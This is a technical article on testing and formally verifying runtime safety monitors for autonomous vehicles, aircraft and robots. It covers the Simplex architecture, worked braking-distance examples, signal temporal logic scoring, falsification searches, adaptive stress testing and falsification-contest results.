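# Testing and formally verifying runtime safety monitors

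## What a runtime safety monitor does and how it can be wrong

A runtime safety monitor observes an autonomous system in operation and predicts whether a safety violation is coming, such as a collision or an aircraft leaving the runway. When the monitor raises an alarm, a simpler and more trusted controller takes over. Engineers have built such monitors for cars, aircraft, drones, robot arms and spacecraft, usually because the system's normal controller is too complex to verify or is a human being. With a monitor in place, the complex controller no longer needs to be proven safe, but somebody has to establish that the monitor raises its alarms when it should, and early enough for the simpler controller to prevent the violation. This has become harder since engineers began to train monitors from data instead of deriving them from equations.

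One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted the impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

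### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS uses the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s with three parts. The main controller performs the task well but is not guaranteed to be safe. The fallback controller may perform the task badly or not at all (it may just brake, hover or level the wings), but it is simple enough to trust. The monitor selects which of the two controls the system. These parts have many other names, including "decision module" for the monitor and "baseline" or "backup" for the fallback.

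*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that hands control to the fallback when the main controller's actions may lead to unsafe behaviour, and hands it back once the system is safe and stable. Some designs hand it back as soon as the alarm condition clears. Others wait for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. A monitor combined with a fallback forms a safety filter, which replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. Some filters make the smallest correction that keeps the system safe and leave the main controller in charge.

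The design is old but still in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) puts a Simplex loop at the lowest level of its scheme for vehicles and drones that rely on large pretrained models. The design is appealing because its safety argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works internally. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it after an update.

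The safety argument therefore depends even more on the other two parts, the monitor and the fallback. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the classic version, in which engineers certify both in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks at run time can replace advance verification of the fallback. A monitor trained from data lacks that advance certification, and there is no further safeguard if it fails to switch to the fallback when it should.

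### A car that needs fifty metres

A monitor that only compares the present state with the requirement is useless for preventing collisions, because it reports a violation only after the collision has happened. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the wall. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the requirement now from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep satisfying it with the control it actually has. To predict a violation, a monitor must detect that the system is about to leave the safe set while there is still time to act.

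Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². Braking from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, here 400/10 = 40 m. Half a second passes between the alarm and the moment the brakes bite, and the car covers another 10 m in that time. At this speed, then, the safe set begins 50 m from the obstacle. For other speeds the gap $d$ has to satisfy

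$$d \ge 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

If the main controller never brakes on its own, the distance at which the monitor raises its alarm settles the outcome:

| Alarm at | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 60 m | stops 10 m short |
| 50 m | stops just at the obstacle |
| 45 m | hits it at about 7 m/s |
| 40 m | hits it at 10 m/s |
| 30 m | hits it at about 14 m/s |
| 10 m or less | hits it at 20 m/s |

If the monitor reports "safe" at 48 m, perhaps because its camera puts the obstacle at 60 m, it has missed an alarm, since a collision follows from this state. If it reports "unsafe" because of a shadow on the road, it has raised a false alarm, and the car brakes hard unnecessarily. An alarm can also be correct but late. If the monitor reports "safe" down to 45 m and then raises the alarm, its prediction is correct but the car still crashes. A late alarm is a run of missed alarms followed by a correct one,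 and a test that checks only whether an alarm came before the crash will count it as a success.

Some false alarms are unavoidable when a monitor cannot predict what the main controller will do. An alarm at 50 m is needless if the driver was about to brake, but the monitor cannot safely wait to find out. False alarms affect safety as well as comfort. Hobbs and colleagues report that, in a study during the development of Auto GCAS, a pilot warned that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

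The monitor's own speed also affects how early it must raise the alarm. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by large vision and language models, notes that the time a monitor takes to make its diagnosis can cause the collision it is meant to prevent, and puts the most elaborate monitors at about one verdict per second. At 20 m/s, the car covers 20 m between two such checks. The monitor would then have to raise its alarm at 70 m, or at 90 m if each verdict also takes a full second to compute. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) likewise notes that if the monitor checks too rarely, the danger can rise a level between checks, and the trusted controller starts too late.

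### Why engineers train monitors from data

The car's monitor needs only one line of arithmetic, but most systems have no such formula. To get an exact answer for them, a monitor would have to run a model checker from each new state. A model checker is a program that explores every behaviour a model of the system allows. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, call this method precise "up to the accuracy of the system's model" but say it takes too much computation for real applications.

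The usual solution is to do the slow computation beforehand. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) sampled states from models that combine continuous motion with abrupt changes of mode. They used a model checker or a simulator to label each state by whether the system could reach an unsafe state from it within a fixed time, then trained a neural network to predict the labels. The network took about a millisecond to classify each state.

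The other reason for learning is that a system often cannot measure its own state directly. A taxiing aircraft, for example, may have to infer its distance from the centreline from a camera image. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) simulated this with a perception network trained only on images from clear mornings. In each of 20 trajectories, rain started after 20 seconds, the position estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway. Equations of motion don't predict how rain affects those estimates, so a monitor for this aircraft has to learn which images, or which conditions such as the weather, indicate danger.

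A trained monitor can make errors that more training won't remove, because its inputs lack the information it needs. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) built a monitor for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the runway. They trained a decision tree on 500 simulations, with the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position as its inputs. The monitor correctly raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow confused the network. But in many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline, and none of the monitor's inputs described skid marks. After the researchers added that input, the monitor learned to switch to the safe controller over long stretches of skid marks and back to TaxiNet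 afterwards.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes the general form of this failure. The filters it studies get information about the surroundings only from the compressed internal representation of a world model, a network that learns to predict how the robot's surroundings will change. If a safe state and an unsafe state share one representation, any filter that uses it gives the same result for the same action in both, so it must be wrong in one of them. A better classifier using the same representation cannot fix this. A second encoder that processes the original image can recover information the world model's encoder dropped, but not information the camera never captured.

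### Choices that come before any evaluation

Whether a monitor's verdict counts as an error depends on decisions that must be made before the first test. Published results are hard to compare when those decisions differ.

A monitor's designers must decide what counts as a violation. Torfah and colleagues required the aircraft to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. For training, they smoothed this requirement by counting a moment as good if the aircraft met it in at least eight of ten later time steps. Their monitor therefore ignores brief excursions by design, which is sensible on a wide runway but not where a brief excursion could be dangerous, such as next to a cliff.

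A monitor's time horizon needs to match the time the fallback takes. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the monitor extrapolates the car's current motion two seconds ahead, it predicts the impact only when the obstacle is 40 m away, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Avoiding the collision takes a horizon of at least 2.5 seconds. Torfah and colleagues set the horizon by how long the contingency plan takes. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses a very short horizon, with an alert required a quarter of a second before failure. The car's brakes would not engage within that time.

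A monitor's score also depends on how the test states are chosen. Phan and colleagues offer three ways to draw them: uniformly over the whole state space, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, or in proportion to how often the system visits each state. If the states are drawn uniformly, most of them will be ones the car never enters.

Disturbances move the boundary between safe and unsafe states. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 3 m/s², it needs about 67 m to stop, or 77 m with the delay. A monitor with a 50 m threshold is correct on dry asphalt, but on this wet road it wrongly treats distances between 50 and 77 m as safe.

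The boundary also depends on the fallback. If the fallback brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the car needs 110 m. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety is a property of the system together with its controller, so the safe set is undefined without a controller. A fallback can also create dangers. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone is supposed to land if its perception fails, but landing wherever it is could put it into trees or onto a road. Their main controller therefore always keeps a safe landing place within reach, and they calibrate the monitor to the perception error this controller can tolerate.

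In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a robot's chance of success depends on the fallback. They saved the full state of simulated robot-arm runs at many points, then restored each point and tried different responses. In one setting, 66 runs failed, and only 14 of them contained a point from which the robot still had at least an even chance of succeeding if it simply carried on. That number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery manoeuvre was also available. In other settings, the same script lowered the chance of success. Whether it is too late to prevent a failure therefore depends on both the robot's state and the available response.

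### "Never" and "seldom"

People make two quite different claims about monitors, and the word "guarantee" covers both.

The universal claim is that the monitor never misses in any state of the model, however rare. For the car, the claim might be that the alarm always comes while the car can still stop, at every speed up to 30 m/s, with braking of at least 5 m/s² and a delay of at most half a second. Such a claim may not hold when the system violates the model's assumptions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports a driving experiment in which a simulated car with perfect perception came safely through all 54 scenarios. With a learned perception module, it collided or left its lane in 45 of them. A correction module backed by a proof prevented 33 of those 45 failures. In the other 12, the real perception errors fell outside the bounds that the proof assumed, so the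 theorem, though true, did not apply.

The statistical claim sets an upper limit on how often the monitor misses danger on a given distribution of cases. Mootz and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets an error margin from held-out data, so that their filter accepts an unsafe action with at most a chosen probability. The guarantee needs no model of the physics and holds for any classifier, though a bad one will tend to refuse more safe actions. It does require the dangerous cases in use to resemble those in the calibration data closely enough that shuffling the two together would not change the probabilities.

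That condition is easy to break because a new controller visits new states. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies filters that add a safety margin to cover the error of a learned model of the motion. Kushwaha and Biron set the margin to cover about 95% of the errors on data from one controller. On the controllers that training then produced, coverage fell as low as 3% for simulated quadrotors. It fell furthest for controllers whose actions differed most from the original controller's. The filter contributed to the drop because it influenced what the new controllers learned to do.

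In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) respond to this sort of drift by adjusting the switching rule during operation, based on the errors the filter has made so far. They say the resulting guarantee is soft rather than hard.

A monitor that has been proved correct for a model can still fail often on a road that differs from the model. A very low miss rate doesn't show that a monitor is always correct either, because it could still fail every time in one rare situation.

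### The monitor alone and the monitor in the loop

An open-loop evaluation feeds the monitor recorded or sampled cases and compares each verdict with the correct one. A closed-loop evaluation runs the monitor with the controllers and their surroundings over time and measures what happens to the car. The two evaluations can give opposite results for the same monitor.

Two hypothetical monitors for the braking car raise their alarms at gaps of 45 m and 55 m. When both are tested at 20 m/s on gaps spread evenly between 0 and 500 m, each is wrong on a 5 m stretch, so each is 99% accurate. But if the main controller fails to detect the obstacle, a car with the first monitor hits it at 7 m/s on every approach, while a car with the second never hits it. Accuracy is an average over all the tested states, but every approach passes through the few in which the first monitor is wrong.

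Published accuracy figures also need careful reading. On six benchmark systems, Phan and colleagues reached accuracies of 99.25% to 99.98%, with false negatives (dangerous states that the network called safe) of up to 0.33%. They count false negatives as a share of all the states tested, so if 1% of states are dangerous, a rate of 0.33% means the network missed a third of them. Retraining and threshold changes brought the worst rate down to 0.15%, though they considered the original range acceptable for many practical applications. For a collision monitor, whether it is acceptable would depend on which dangerous states the network still misses.

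The chance of a missed warning also depends on whether errors repeat. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and should raise its alarm once the car is within 60 m, but each check has a 5% chance of missing. The car gets five checks before the 50 m mark. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all five would be about three in ten million. But five camera images taken within half a second are nearly identical, and a network that misreads the first will probably misread the rest, so the true figure could be close to 5%. Tests on single images can't show how often misses repeat.

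*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends running the same scenarios with and without the monitor, and counting both the failures it averted and its unnecessary interventions. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) defined three measures for this comparison: the safety gained, the remaining hazard, and the loss of availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied them to a runway detector that erred on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability loss of about 0.3. These figures are based on counts of images, so they don't show how many landings would have gone wrong.

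Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues asked whether, in closed loop, a robot does better by acting on a monitor's alarm than by ignoring it. The monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts based on conventional measures of detection and timing, but in 15 comparisons with a robot that never intervenes, they never did better. The failures were unfinished tasks, which lost time but broke nothing, so a needless reset counted heavily. If the failures were crashes, the trade-off between needless resets and missed failures would be different, but the detection scores would be the same.

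### What a failed search and a failed proof mean

Methods for checking a monitor come at the problem from two sides, and each side has an outcome that is easy to misread.

Falsification is an automated search, usually in simulation, for a run that violates the requirement. If the search finds one, it shows that the requirement can be violated, at least to the extent that the simulator is accurate. If it finds none, there may still be violations in the states it did not try. For example, ten thousand approaches on a dry road without a crash do not show whether a crash would occur on a wet road. The tester can estimate a crash rate from these runs only if they were drawn at random from the conditions of use, and a search that deliberately steers towards violations does not draw them that way.

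Many proof methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some that it cannot. If this set contains no collision, none is possible in the model. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, provided the model is right. If the set does contain a collision, the collision may be an artefact of the approximation. Suppose an analysis follows the braking car in one-second steps and conservatively assumes that throughout each step the car keeps the speed it had at the start. The calculated braking distance is 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 m, but the car needs only 40 m. Including the delay, the required gap is 60 m, so the analysis reports a possible collision from 55 m, although the car would stop 5 m short. Steps of a tenth of a second reduce the calculated braking distance to 41 m but take ten times as much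 computation.

A method is complete if it also confirms every safe system as safe. The problem is undecidable in general for the commonly used models that combine continuous and discrete behaviour, and Cairoli and colleagues note that no existing tool is both sound and complete. An unsuccessful search and an over-approximation that touches the unsafe states therefore both give the verdict "unknown", which Cairoli and colleagues advise treating as unsafe. Phan and colleagues planned to do the same when labelling states. Their tool first tried to prove that a state was safe and, if that failed, tried to prove it unsafe. They planned to label the state unsafe if both proofs failed, but in their experiments one of the two always succeeded.

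A monitor designed with the same caution would err only towards false alarms. Torfah and colleagues argue against this because people typically come to ignore a monitor that raises many alarms. They prefer to allow both kinds of error but penalise missed alarms more heavily. For TaxiNet, this led to more false alarms and fewer undetected runway departures, but it did not guarantee that there would be none.

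## Searching for dangerous situations the monitor misses

A single run in which the monitor reports "safe" and the car then crashes disproves the claim that the monitor never misses a danger. Falsification tools search for such runs automatically. They need only a simulator that turns disturbances into trajectories, so they also work on neural networks and on compiled software that the tester cannot inspect. The search is hard because a good monitor rarely fails and there are far too many possible conditions to try them all.

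### From simulator to counterexample

The tester first connects the main controller, the monitor and the fallback to a simulator of the vehicle and its surroundings. The simulator must produce the inputs the monitor will get in operation, such as camera images for the taxiing network TaxiNet. A simulator also holds information that a real aircraft cannot measure, so Torfah and colleagues give the monitor only data that the aircraft could reliably observe.

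Next, the tester describes the disturbances with numbers that the search can vary. Torfah and colleagues use VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for testing systems with learned parts, and Scenic, a language for writing a scene as a probability distribution. In their taxiing scenario, the aircraft starts up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 m down the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. The time of day ranges from 6 am to 6 pm, and it rains in a third of the runs, only under certain cloud types. The search then varies a few numbers instead of every pixel of an image, and a failure comes with a description an engineer can use, such as heavy rain at 4 pm.

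Some disturbances, such as how hard the driver ahead presses the accelerator, change during a run. Testers usually split the run into segments and hold the value constant in each, so five-second segments reduce a 100-second signal to 20 numbers. The search covers only conditions that testers represent with parameters, so it leaves out road friction if they don't vary it.

The tester then defines a score for how close a run came to a violation, and an optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next run. When a run scores below zero, indicating a violation, the tester replays it to check that the violation recurs, looks for the cause, and groups it with other runs that share that cause. For safety filters trained by reinforcement learning, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) lists unfamiliar sensor inputs, a wrong model of the motion,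 and a badly learned estimate of how safe each state is as causes of failure. These need different repairs, so grouping failures by cause helps whoever has to fix the monitor.

### Scoring a run with signal temporal logic

Most tools take the score from signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, for example "the gap exceeds 2 m". Operators such as "not", "and", "until" and "always" combine these statements, and the last two apply over a stated time interval. An STL requirement is either true or false of a run, but it also has a robustness value, which Cairoli and colleagues explain as how much noise the run could tolerate before that result changed. A run with a positive value satisfies the requirement, and one with a negative value violates it.

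If a basic statement has the form $g(s_t) > 0$, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, its robustness is simply $g(s_t)$. For "and" and "always" the rules are

$$\rho_{\varphi \wedge \psi}(t) = \min\big(\rho_\varphi(t),\ \rho_\psi(t)\big), \qquad \rho_{\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi}(t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho_\varphi(t').$$

The robustness of an "and" is the minimum of its two parts' robustness values, and that of an "always" is the minimum over the time it covers. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum instead, and "not" reverses the sign.

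Take the braking car from the previous section, which travels at 20 m/s and gets its alarm 60 m from the obstacle. Suppose the requirement is that for five seconds the gap always exceeds 2 m and the speed always stays below 22 m/s. Sampled once a second, the run looks like this:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Gap − 2 | Speed (m/s) | 22 − speed | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
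| 1 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 8.0 |

The "and" gives the values in the last column, and the "always" takes their minimum, so the robustness is 2. That value comes from the speed at the start, not the obstacle. If the alarm came at 55 m, the car would stop only 5 m short of the obstacle, but the score would still be 2. The score therefore doesn't show an optimiser searching for a collision that the later alarm brought the car closer to one. It starts to fall only when the car stops less than 4 m from the obstacle.

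### Aiming the search at the monitor

A search guided by this score finds crashes, but missed alarms may not have caused them. The monitor may have raised the alarm in time but the fallback failed, or the obstacle may have appeared too late for any alarm to help. To isolate missed alarms, the tester can record the monitor's outputs without letting it switch controllers. The tester then searches for a run that ends in a violation even though the monitor still output "safe" at the last moment when the fallback could have prevented the violation.

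Let $x$ stand for all the disturbances in a run and $\rho(x)$ for the robustness of the safety requirement. Let $t^*(x)$ be the last time at which starting the fallback would still avoid the violation. Let $a_t(x)$ be the monitor's margin at time $t$, positive when it reports "safe" and negative when it raises the alarm. The search then minimises

$$J(x) = \max\Big(\rho(x),\ -\min_{t \le t^*(x)} a_t(x)\Big).$$

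$J$ is negative only if the run ends in a violation and the monitor reported "safe" at every check up to $t^*$. The earlier checks matter because an alarm at any of them would have started the fallback. The tester discards runs in which a violation was already unavoidable at the start, since they have no $t^*$.

Suppose the car's monitor raises its alarm when the camera estimates that the obstacle is less than 52 m away, and the main controller never brakes. The last useful moment comes at a true gap of 50 m. If the camera overestimates the distance by $e$ metres, the monitor's margin there is $50 + e - 52 = e - 2$. An error of 1 m gives $J = 1$, an error of 1.5 m gives $J = 0.5$, and any error above 2 m causes a missed alarm. The optimiser can follow this slope, but there would be no slope if the monitor only output "safe" or "unsafe", so testers should use the network's continuous output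 where they can get it.

For most systems there is no formula for $t^*$, so the tester can save the simulator's state at many points and start the fallback from each, much as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did with their robot arms. In one analysis, they defined the last useful moment as the last point at which the robot still had an even chance of success if it carried on. Every monitor they tested raised its alarm after that point in more than half of the episodes that had both such a point and an alarm. They caution that this alone doesn't show poor timing, because the chance of recovery often disappeared early in the run, so they compared the monitors with artificially generated alarms on the same episodes.

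The disturbances should also include the timing of the monitor's checks. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots with a trusted fallback, the monitor checks the state at least once in every interval $\Delta$ and switches to the fallback if the robot could leave the safe set within $2\Delta$, so at least one check happens while there is still time to act. Without such a margin, a monitor can fail just because of when its checks happen. For example, a monitor with a threshold of exactly 50 m and ten checks a second may check at 50.1 m, raise no alarm, and check next at 48.1 m, which is too late.

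### Which search to use

Random sampling is the obvious first attempt because it needs no score and, unlike a guided search, can also yield a failure rate. A variant called adaptive random testing picks each new test far from the earlier ones that passed. According to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), the method relies on failures forming contiguous regions, so it should help little if failures are isolated points.

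Global optimisation methods, such as simulated annealing and evolutionary search, suit problems with a moderate number of parameters and a score that changes gradually. When one simulation takes hours, the tester can fit a fast approximate model to a few simulation runs, search the model for failures, and confirm each one on the simulator. These methods usually treat a whole run as one point in the search space and ignore the order of events within it.

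Tree search builds runs step by step and can return to promising partial runs to extend them, which helps when a failure takes a long sequence of events. Some versions grow the tree towards randomly chosen target states, which requires measuring the distance between states. It is unclear how to do that when a state combines metres, angles and modes. Reinforcement learning also works step by step, but it trains an adversary to choose each disturbance based on the current state. A tester can guide it using partial runs, before their outcomes are known.

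### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. An oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last second, and a search that returns this crash has taught the engineer little. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. Given a model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of how likely each disturbance is in each state, and a set $E$ of failure states, they solve

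$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

A reinforcement learning agent acts as the adversary. Its actions are the disturbances, and its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft during a run. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a higher total means a more likely run. If the bonus is large enough, the agent first finds a failure and then looks for more probable ways to cause it. The bonus is the same for narrow and severe failures. To test a monitor with this method, the tester can count a run as a failure when $J$ is negative and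 use $J$ as the miss distance otherwise.

Suppose the camera's error at each check is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the last two useful checks fall at 52 m and 50 m. Errors of 0 m and 2 m, respectively, are just enough to keep the monitor reporting "safe". Errors of 6 m at both checks would have the same effect, but their log-likelihood is lower by $(36 + 36 - 4)/8 = 8.5$, which makes them about 5,000 times less likely. The agent should therefore settle on the smaller errors.

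The ranking is reliable only if the disturbance model is accurate. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, but successive camera images tend to have similar errors. If the error stays the same from one check to the next, an error of 0 m is almost never followed by one of 2 m, and two 6 m errors in a row are as likely as one.

Lee and colleagues also could neither read nor set the software's internal state, so they had the agent choose random seeds instead of disturbances. A seed determines everything the simulator's random number generator produces in that step, so replaying the same seeds from the start brings the system back to the same state.

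Their algorithm keeps a tree of the seed sequences tried so far. In each iteration it starts a new run at the root and works down the tree. At a node with $N$ visits, it adds a fresh random seed if the node has fewer than $kN^\alpha$ of them, where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Otherwise it picks the seed $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N(x)}},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the average return after that seed, $N(x)$ is how often the algorithm has tried it, and $c$ sets the preference for neglected seeds. When the run leaves the known tree, the algorithm adds one node, finishes the run with random seeds, and updates the averages along the path. It also stores the best complete run, which anyone can replay from its seeds.

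On prototypes of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, this search found near-collisions where random simulation found none in the same computing time. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same formulation to ships.

The differential form of the method looks for failures of one system that another avoids. It runs two simulators side by side, identical except for the system under test, and feeds both the same seeds. Let $F_i$ be 1 if simulator $i$ ends in a failure and 0 if not. The total reward is

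$$R_E(F_1 - F_2) - d_1(1 - F_1) + d_2(1 - F_2) + \sum_t \big(\log p_{1,t} + \log p_{2,t}\big).$$

The agent's reward is highest when the first system fails and the second stays far from failure. Engineers can use this to check whether a new version has introduced faults. It would also work for testing a learned monitor against a slow but exact reference monitor in the second simulator. If only the first car crashes, the learned monitor is probably at fault, and engineers don't need to compute $t^*$. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the same seed can produce different disturbances once the two runs diverge.

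### How well current tools search

ARCH-COMP, a yearly contest, compares falsification tools on shared models. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools and for plain random sampling. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The targets are control systems, such as an automatic gearbox and a line of five cars. None is a learned monitor, but the search problem has the same form.

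The table shows results for four requirements under the contest's fixed input format. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, ForeSee uses tree search, and GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
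| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1.0) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (18.8) | 10 (20.7) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (1.0) |
| If engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472.2) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) |
| Timing rule for gaps between five cars | 10 (37.4) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52.2) | 7 (250.9) |

The language model broke the first speed limit on its first attempt in every trial, while random sampling never broke it. Anyone who reads the requirement would try full throttle and no brake, but random sampling rarely holds the throttle down for 20 seconds. On the rule for five cars, the language model failed in three trials, while random sampling succeeded in all ten with far fewer simulations. Guidance can even make a search less effective. On the requirement that combines engine and road speed, ARIsTEO, which first searches an approximate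 model that is faster to run, succeeded in only four trials.

Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner. The results also reflect different amounts of human help. The team behind the tool ATheNA reverse-engineered each model and wrote an extra scoring function for every requirement. A tester with a new monitor would have to repeat that work.

### Searches for the failures of learned monitors

Most of this work targets controllers and perception networks rather than the monitor itself. Phan and colleagues trained a neural network monitor over several rounds, each time searching for dangerous states that it classified as safe, adding them to the training data, and retraining it. This makes the network more conservative.

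They also produced dangerous states without searching, by reversing the equations of motion and simulating backwards from an unsafe state. The system can reach that unsafe state from every state along the way. They used these states to balance the training data, but a tester could also use them to check a finished monitor. For the braking car, a tester would start at the moment of a 5 m/s impact and run the braking backwards until the speed is 20 m/s. The car is then 37.5 m from the obstacle, or 47.5 m with the half-second delay. A monitor that reports "safe" there has missed an alarm. The method works only if the model's abrupt changes can be run in reverse, which rules out many simulators.

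Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, searched for the boundary between safe and hazardous combinations of a driving scenario and a learned component's outputs. A monitor for that component has to learn this boundary. The search evolves scenarios and outputs separately and tests them in combination, which keeps each part of the problem small. It treats the boundary as probabilistic because similar inputs can lead to very different outcomes. In a simulated driving study, it found more distinct points near the boundary than a genetic algorithm or random search.

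*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses a forecast based on the vehicles' motion to find near misses in ordinary test drives, then runs variations of a short clip around each one. The study compares this forecast with SelfOracle, a learned predictor of misbehaviour. A monitor like SelfOracle is a sensible guide for testing the driving system, but it works poorly for finding its own missed alarms because it steers the search away from situations it wrongly classifies as safe.

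*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports simulated tests of a monitor for a perception network. In one failure, sun glare hid a pedestrian from the network for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor warned in more than 93% of the failures and missed two. The paper attributes a miss to a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor. That distinction helps engineers decide what to repair, but the car gets no warning in either case, so a search should count both kinds of miss.

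### How a search misleads

A flat score is the easiest problem to notice. The best score stays the same for hundreds of simulations, even though the optimiser tries very different inputs. This often happens because, as in the hand-computed example, one quantity hides another when their units differ in scale. ForeSee avoids this by choosing one part of the requirement at a time and lowering that part's score directly, so it never compares engine revolutions with road speed. The formula for $J$ has the same scale problem if the safety requirement is in metres and the monitor's margin ranges from −1 to 1.

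Some failures found in the simulator would hardly ever happen outside it. Searching for the most likely failure paths helps, but someone who knows the system still has to review each replay. Lee and colleagues judged some of the pilots' sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make such blunders less common. The likelihood of a path is a density for one exact sequence of disturbances, so it is useful only for ranking paths, not for estimating how often failures happen.

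Other failures come from the simulation software or from the tool. FalCAuN, another contest entry, looks at signals only at fixed points in time, and some of its reported violations disappeared when the organisers checked the behaviour in between. Checking only at fixed times can also hide a real failure. For example, a simulator that tests for contact once a second can let a car at 20 m/s pass straight through a 5 m truck. In another case, the checking software rejected valid tests because exporting them had rounded a throttle angle up to the forbidden value of 61.2 degrees. Rerunning a failure with a smaller time step or in a different simulator exposes many of these artefacts. However, Sharifi notes that testers cannot always control the random paths of pedestrians in simulators such as CARLA, so the rerun may be unreliable.

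A long list of failures may contain many near-copies of the same one. Once an optimiser finds a camera error of 2.1 m that makes the monitor miss a danger, errors of 2.2 m and 2.3 m will do the same. Sharifi therefore counted two solutions as distinct only if they differed by more than a set threshold, and repeated the count for several thresholds. The contest's success rates don't measure variety, because a trial needs only one violation to succeed.

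It is dangerous to assume that a system is safe because a search found no violation. One requirement in the contest concerns the distance between the last two of the five cars. Random sampling found no violation in ten trials, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found one in eight of ten. Part-X, a method that also estimates what share of the input space leads to a violation, found none either, and both ends of its 95% confidence interval for that share were zero.

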